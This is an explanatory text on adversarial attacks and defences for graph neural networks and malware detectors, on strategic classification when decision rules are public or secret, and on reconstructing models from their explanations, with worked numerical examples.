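Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD by 21 points and lowered clean accuracy by two. The filter helped against poisoning but made the network more vulnerable to PGD. The PGD result is not quite a fair test of the filter, because the framework runs it before training and not again on the graph that PGD has altered. The filter also lowered clean accuracy by eight points, compared with at most 0.2 in the 2019 tests, so its threshold was probably much stricter.

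Each defence lost some of its benefit when combined with another. Under both attacks at once, accuracy was 57% for the filter with adversarial training and 42% for the filter with gradient regularisation. CLGA did not account for the filter, so a poisoning attack adapted to it could probably do more damage. PGD in this framework can change either features or links, and a result for one wouldn't carry over to the other.

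### Do defences make graph explanations better?

A defence might also change how well an analyst can understand a GNN. Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness questions the interpretability of graph neural networks*, applied seven defences to six GNNs on five graphs and measured the quality of GNNExplainer's explanations. One measure is the share of features that an explanation includes, and another is how much the explanation changes when the researchers add a little noise to the graph. Lower is better for both. The table shows results for two-layer GNNs.

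| Defence | Share of features, citation graphs | Movement, citation graphs | Share of features, shop graphs | Movement, shop graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Adversarial training | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Jaccard filter | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| GNNGuard | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Quantisation | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

Explanations were far more stable with adversarial training than with no defence, and less stable only than with some of the other defences. The paper nevertheless concludes that adversarial training harms stability. For three-layer GNNs on the shop graphs, every defence lowered fidelity, a measure of how well the explanation reproduces the model's behaviour, from 0.93 to about 0.85. The paper's claim that the defences otherwise improve explanations therefore isn't quite right either.

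The gains in stability may partly reflect shorter explanations. If two explanations each give full weight to 35 features and share none, the distance between them is $\sqrt{70} \approx 8.4$. If each contains only one feature, the distance is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$, although they disagree just as completely.

Quantisation rounds features to eight levels, which should leave the yes/no word features of Cora and Citeseer almost unchanged, yet it appeared to help about as much as the real defences. Something else may therefore have differed between the defended and undefended models. The Jaccard filter's threshold was 0.4, so two papers with 20 listed words each would need 12 in common to keep their link. The filter probably deletes most of the graph's links, leaving far fewer to explain.

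The benchmark doesn't report accuracy under attack, so it can't show whether the defences that gave the most stable explanations also gave the most robust predictions.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare an interpretable detector with an adversarially trained one, an experimenter should set both to the same false alarm rate, not just keep both below the same cap. In the competition, Sec-SVM raised 27 fewer false alarms than DeepTrust. Testing an ordinary linear model and an ordinary network at that same rate would show how much each defence adds. The results should also include the share of unaltered malware that each detector catches, because attacks can't lower the detection rate much if a detector already misses most malware.

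The attacker should have the same budget against every detector and follow the same rules about which features it can add or remove. For malware, counting edits to real apps would be even better.

PAD-SMA needs much more computation than simpler adversarial training, and one explanation-based method took at least four times as long as Int to train. A readable model may save analysts time when they investigate a false alarm, but none of these studies measured that.

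A white-box attacker with equal knowledge of every detector would still attack each type differently, sorting the weights of a linear detector, following gradients through a network, and attacking both of DeepTrust's networks together. Sorting gives the linear detector's exact robustness when each feature can change independently, while a gradient attack gives only an upper bound on the network's robustness. If the linear detector's exact robustness is above this bound, the linear detector is more robust at that budget. If it is below, the network may be more robust, or the attack may have been too weak.

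## Does it help to keep the model secret?

A lender with an interpretable model can tell an applicant exactly why it turned them down, for example because of a short credit history or too many recent credit checks. The explanation can help an honest applicant correct an error or improve their chances next time, but it can also help a fraudster choose what to fake. Keeping the model secret withholds this information from both. Secrecy weakens attackers who have no other way to learn about the model, but attackers can often reconstruct it from its answers, and hiding it can also lead to worse decisions about honest people.

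### Raising the threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game in which a decision-maker publishes a rule and people then alter their features, at a cost, to satisfy it. In one example, a school uses the number of books in a family's home to predict how well a child will do. Parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books.

Let $f(x)$ be $+1$ if the rule accepts a person with features $x$ and $-1$ if it doesn't, and let $c(x, x')$ be the cost of changing $x$ to $x'$. A person's best response is the change that leaves them best off:

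$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'} \ \big[f(x') - c(x, x')\big].$$

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so nobody changes their features to be accepted if the change would lose them more than 2. The decision-maker wants the decision after the change, $f(\Delta(x))$, to be right for the person's original features.

Suppose a lender uses a single score, and only applicants with a true score of 10 or more will repay. Applicants will raise their apparent score by up to 2 points to get a loan, even if they only break even by doing so. With a threshold of 10, everyone with a true score of at least 8 passes, including those below 10, who won't repay. If the lender sets the threshold at 12 instead, only people with a true score of at least 10 pass, so every decision is right.

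But good applicants between 10 and 12 now have to work to look better than they are. And if changes are harder for some people than for others, the higher threshold causes new errors.

| True score | Can afford to add | Will repay? | Threshold of 10 | Threshold of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 2 | no | passes after adding 1.5 | fails |
| 9.5 | 3 | no | passes after adding 0.5 | passes after adding 2.5 |
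| 10.5 | 2 | yes | passes | passes after adding 1.5 |
| 10.5 | 1 | yes | passes | fails |

An applicant who would repay a loan may not have the money to make the changes that would show it, while another who won't repay can afford changes that hide this. If such changes cost poorer people more, the higher threshold shuts out poor applicants who would repay.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change has a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. They prove that for general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and simulated the gaming. The method beat an ordinary SVM even when spammers altered their reviews only a little and the assumed costs were inaccurate.

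### Guessing a secret threshold

Suppose the lender keeps the threshold of 12 secret, so applicants have to guess it from what happened to people they know. If they guess 11.9, everyone with a true score between 9.9 and 11.9 moves up to 11.9 and fails. Those between 11.9 and 12 see no need to change, and they fail too. An error of only 0.1 therefore leads the lender to turn away every good applicant below 12. A guess of 12.1 does much less harm, because only those between 10 and 10.1 wrongly think the threshold is out of reach.

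In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) call the resulting increase in the error rate the price of opacity. They measured it on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform, using a rule designed for applicants who know it. Each simulated applicant estimated the rule from past decisions. Secrecy lowered the rule's accuracy by about nine percentage points when applicants saw few decisions, and still by about four points when they saw 4,096.

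Secrecy was worst for applicants with few contacts to learn from. When applicants had seen only a few decisions, the secret rule turned down roughly half of the good applicants who would have passed if it had been public. One simulated applicant would have passed with her original features, but nearly all her contacts had been unsuccessful, and she misjudged the rule, changed her features and failed. These results depend on the simulated behaviour, and "good" refers to applicants' risk ratings from Prosper, not whether they later repaid.

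The losses come from combining secrecy with a rule designed on the assumption that people will adapt to it. If the lender had left the threshold at 10 and nobody had guessed it or changed anything, every decision would have been right. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy reduced errors, and they note that a decision-maker who ignores gaming but keeps the rule secret can do better than one who uses the best public rule. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary but warn that it "is not a robust solution" because outsiders can learn about a rule from its decisions. In Germany, for example, a campaign collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of SCHUFA, a credit bureau.

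### Manipulation graphs

Most rules use more than one feature, and a manipulation graph describes the changes people can make to them. Its nodes are all the possible feature vectors, and an arrow runs from $x$ to $x'$ if someone with features $x$ can change them to $x'$. The toy app from the first section lacks three of the five features, so if an attacker can add up to two, arrows run from the app's vector to six others.

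An arrow here is a possible change to one person's features, whereas a link in the graphs that a GNN classifies connects two accounts or papers. Many of the nodes are feature vectors that nobody currently has.

A decision-maker may not know the manipulation graph. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) proposes learning an approximate one from pairs of original and altered feature vectors. The method looks for a graph that contains most of the observed changes without too many other arrows.

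### Mistakes under a hidden rule

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) uses manipulation graphs to study a decision-maker who learns from one person after another. In each round, the decision-maker picks a rule, a person changes their features, and the decision-maker then sees the changed features and the right answer. If the rule is public, the person responds to it. If it is hidden, they respond to a weighted average of all past rules, in which each rule counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one after it. An example of the hidden case is a college that publishes last year's cut-off score but not this year's.

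Let $d$ be the number of mistakes the best learner would make in the worst case if nobody changed their features. Let $k_{\text{out}}$ be the largest number of vectors that anyone can reach, and $k_{\text{in}}$ the largest number of vectors from which people can reach the same one. With a public rule, the worst-case number of mistakes is roughly $k_{\text{out}}\, d$. With a hidden rule, Shao and colleagues guarantee, up to logarithmic factors, only

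$$\frac{k_{\text{in}}\, k_{\text{out}}\, d}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $k_{\text{in}} = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that is up to 50 times as many. The proofs show that each of the two extra factors is unavoidable in some cases, but not that both can apply in full at once. The decision-maker can also always limit its mistakes to a small multiple of the number of rules it is choosing from.

The factor $k_{\text{in}}$ appears because hiding the rule also hides information from the decision-maker. When the rule is public, people who can't pass have no reason to change their features, so the decision-maker sees their true features and can learn from a wrong rejection. If the rule is hidden, they may change their features in the hope of passing. If five types of applicant can all reach the same feature vector, the decision-maker learns from a wrong rejection only that it was wrong about one of the five.

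The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because people keep adapting to old rules. Suppose a lender has long favoured applicants with a second credit card and now favours those with a savings account. An applicant who can afford only one will choose the card until the new rule makes up more than half of the weighted average, which takes seven rounds if $\gamma = 0.9$ and 69 if $\gamma = 0.99$. Until then, the lender keeps rejecting good applicants who chose the card.

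The assumptions are strong. One of the candidate rules must make no mistakes once people respond to it, and the learner must not make random choices. The decision-maker also has to find out the right answer every time, but a lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Most importantly, people under a hidden rule are assumed to know every earlier rule exactly, so the comparison is between current and outdated knowledge. It doesn't show how well a detector would do against an attacker who has never seen any version of it.

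### Random rules

A decision-maker could also draw a rule at random for each person. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, favour revealing the drawn rule before the person responds. They cite an earlier result that if people know only the probabilities, the number of mistakes the decision-maker makes beyond those of the best fixed rule can grow in proportion to the number of people. If people see the drawn rule, this excess can grow more slowly.

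Their own results show that randomness helps only for a limited time. Let $T$ be the number of people and $\Delta$ the largest number of neighbours in the manipulation graph. If a perfect rule exists, every learner makes, in the worst case, at least about

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{T d},\ d\,\Delta\big\}$$

mistakes on average, leaving out constants. For $d = 5$ and $\Delta = 20$, this is 50 for the first 500 people and reaches 100 at 2,000. A learner that makes no random choices already has a lower bound of about 100, so beyond 2,000 people randomness can't improve on it by more than constants and logarithms. For shorter periods, Hutton and colleagues give a random method that comes close to the new bound.

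One of their methods occasionally accepts a person regardless of their features. People who know in advance that they will be accepted have no reason to change their features, so the decision-maker sees the true ones. With 100 candidate rules and 10,000 people, the method accepts about 2% of the people this way. A lender might tolerate a few bad loans in return for the information, but a malware scanner could not safely announce that it will accept the next app.

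### When one person's change helps another

If a lender uses a GNN, people's best responses depend on one another. Eilat, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Classification with Graph Neural Networks*, study classifiers that combine a person's own features $x_i$ with a summary of the neighbours' features $\bar x_i$:

$$\phi_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,x_i + \alpha_i\,\bar x_i .$$

With a larger $\alpha_i$, people gain less from changing their own features and more from changes their neighbours make. In the next example, the threshold is 10 and everyone can raise their own score by up to 2. Applicant A has no neighbours. B and C each have A as their only neighbour, with $\alpha = 0.6$.

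| Applicant | Own score | Combined score at first | After A adds 2 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8.0 | 10.0 | passes |
| B | 8 | 8.0 | 9.2 | adds 2 and passes |
| C | 10.5 | 9.0 | 10.2 | passes without changing anything |

At first, neither B nor C could have reached the threshold alone. Eilat and colleagues call people like C hitchhikers. They prove that each person changes their features at most once, but that one change can set off a chain of changes as long as the number of people. Averaging over many neighbours protects an account from one altered neighbour, as described in the second section, but it gives much less protection when all the neighbours have a reason to change.

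They trained a GNN that anticipates three rounds of such responses and tested it on citation graphs, simulating the changes and merging the topics into two classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Graph | Ordinary training, no changes | Ordinary training, with changes | Training that anticipates changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.0 | 52.6 | 77.5 |
| Citeseer | 77.1 | 61.1 | 75.2 |
| PubMed | 91.3 | 19.0 | 82.4 |

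The recovery on PubMed is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that rejected everyone would have scored at least 72%. In this model, changes can only turn rejections into acceptances, so everyone the ordinary GNN rightly accepted before the changes still passes afterwards. The 19.0% therefore implies that at most about 28% of the test nodes belonged to the class that should pass.

### Learning the model from its explanations

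Everyone in these GNN experiments knew the rule. If the owner hides the rule but still explains the model's decisions, the explanations can reveal it. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues study explanations that consist of the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input. For a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$, this gradient is $w$, so a single explanation reveals every weight.

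A neural network takes more work. Milli and colleagues consider networks with one hidden layer of $h$ units,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max\big(a_i^\top x,\ 0\big).$$

Each unit is either on or off at a given input, and the gradient is the sum of $w_i a_i$ over the units that are on. For example, the gradient of $f(x) = 2\max(x_1, 0) - 3\max(x_2, 0)$ is $(2, -3)$ where both inputs are positive and $(0, -3)$ where only $x_2$ is positive. Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives $(2, 0)$, the first unit's contribution.

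The reconstruction method searches along a random line for the points where the gradient changes and subtracts the gradients on either side of each one. This gives each unit's weights up to sign, and solving a set of linear equations then determines the signs. For a model with $h$ units, the method needs on the order of $h \log h$ queries, regardless of the number of features. An attacker who sees only the model's outputs needs on the order of $dh$, where $d$ here is the number of features. With 10,000 features and 32 units, ignoring constants, that is about 110 queries for the reconstruction method and 320,000 for the attacker who sees only outputs.

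For larger networks, the researchers trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. For one CIFAR-10 image classifier, ten queries with random noise as input were enough to train a copy with 50% accuracy. Without gradients, 10,000 queries gave 11%, about as good as guessing among ten classes. Averaging the gradients over noisy versions of the input, a common way to make explanations clearer, didn't prevent the copying at the settings they tried.

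These attackers could ask for a full gradient at any input. A lender that gives each real applicant a few main reasons for its decision reveals much less each time, and a malware scanner with yes/no features wouldn't accept the fractional inputs that the search uses.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to acceptance. This is probably the most useful kind of explanation for an honest applicant, but Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) point out that the suggested features lie close to the decision boundary, which helps an attacker train a copy of the model. One such explanation can be enough to recover a linear rule. Suppose an applicant with features (2, 3) learns that the nearest acceptable features, measured in a straight line, are (4, 4). The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the weights are proportional to the change in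 features, (2, 1). The boundary passes through (4, 4), so the rule is $2x_1 + x_2 \ge 12$.

### Applicants and attackers

Secrecy still helps somewhat. In the previous section, the malware detector PAD-SMA held up much better against attackers who didn't know about its tamper detector. A defender can also make the model slower to learn by limiting queries and returning verdicts instead of scores. However, the defender has to keep the model secret for as long as it is in use, while an attacker needs to learn it only once and can then share it. That is a good reason to test a defence against an attacker who knows it, even if the owner plans to keep it secret. Publishing a linear model gives away less if its weights are even, because no feature is then a much better choice for the attacker than any other.

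Results about applicants don't carry over directly to malware authors, because both sides gain when a good applicant passes, while the defender only loses when a malware author evades a scanner. Strategic classification is therefore not a zero-sum game. Hutton and colleagues note that under a public rule, gaming causes errors only when it helps someone who should fail. In the last example, C had a good score of 10.5, so the change that wrongly let A and B through also corrected a mistake about C.

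A stricter threshold also depends on honest people adapting to it. Loan applicants might do so if they know the rule, but most developers of harmless apps never think about how a malware detector scores them. If the defender makes the detector stricter to allow for gaming, those apps cause more false alarms. Fraudsters may also have more resources than honest applicants and can apply under many names, so a threshold based on what an ordinary person can manage may not stop them.

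Whether secrecy helps also depends on which features the model uses. When a lender publishes a rule that rewards holding several credit cards, people may open accounts that have nothing to do with whether they will repay. If the rule instead rewards years of verified payments, which are hard to fake, people who respond by paying their bills on time become better borrowers.
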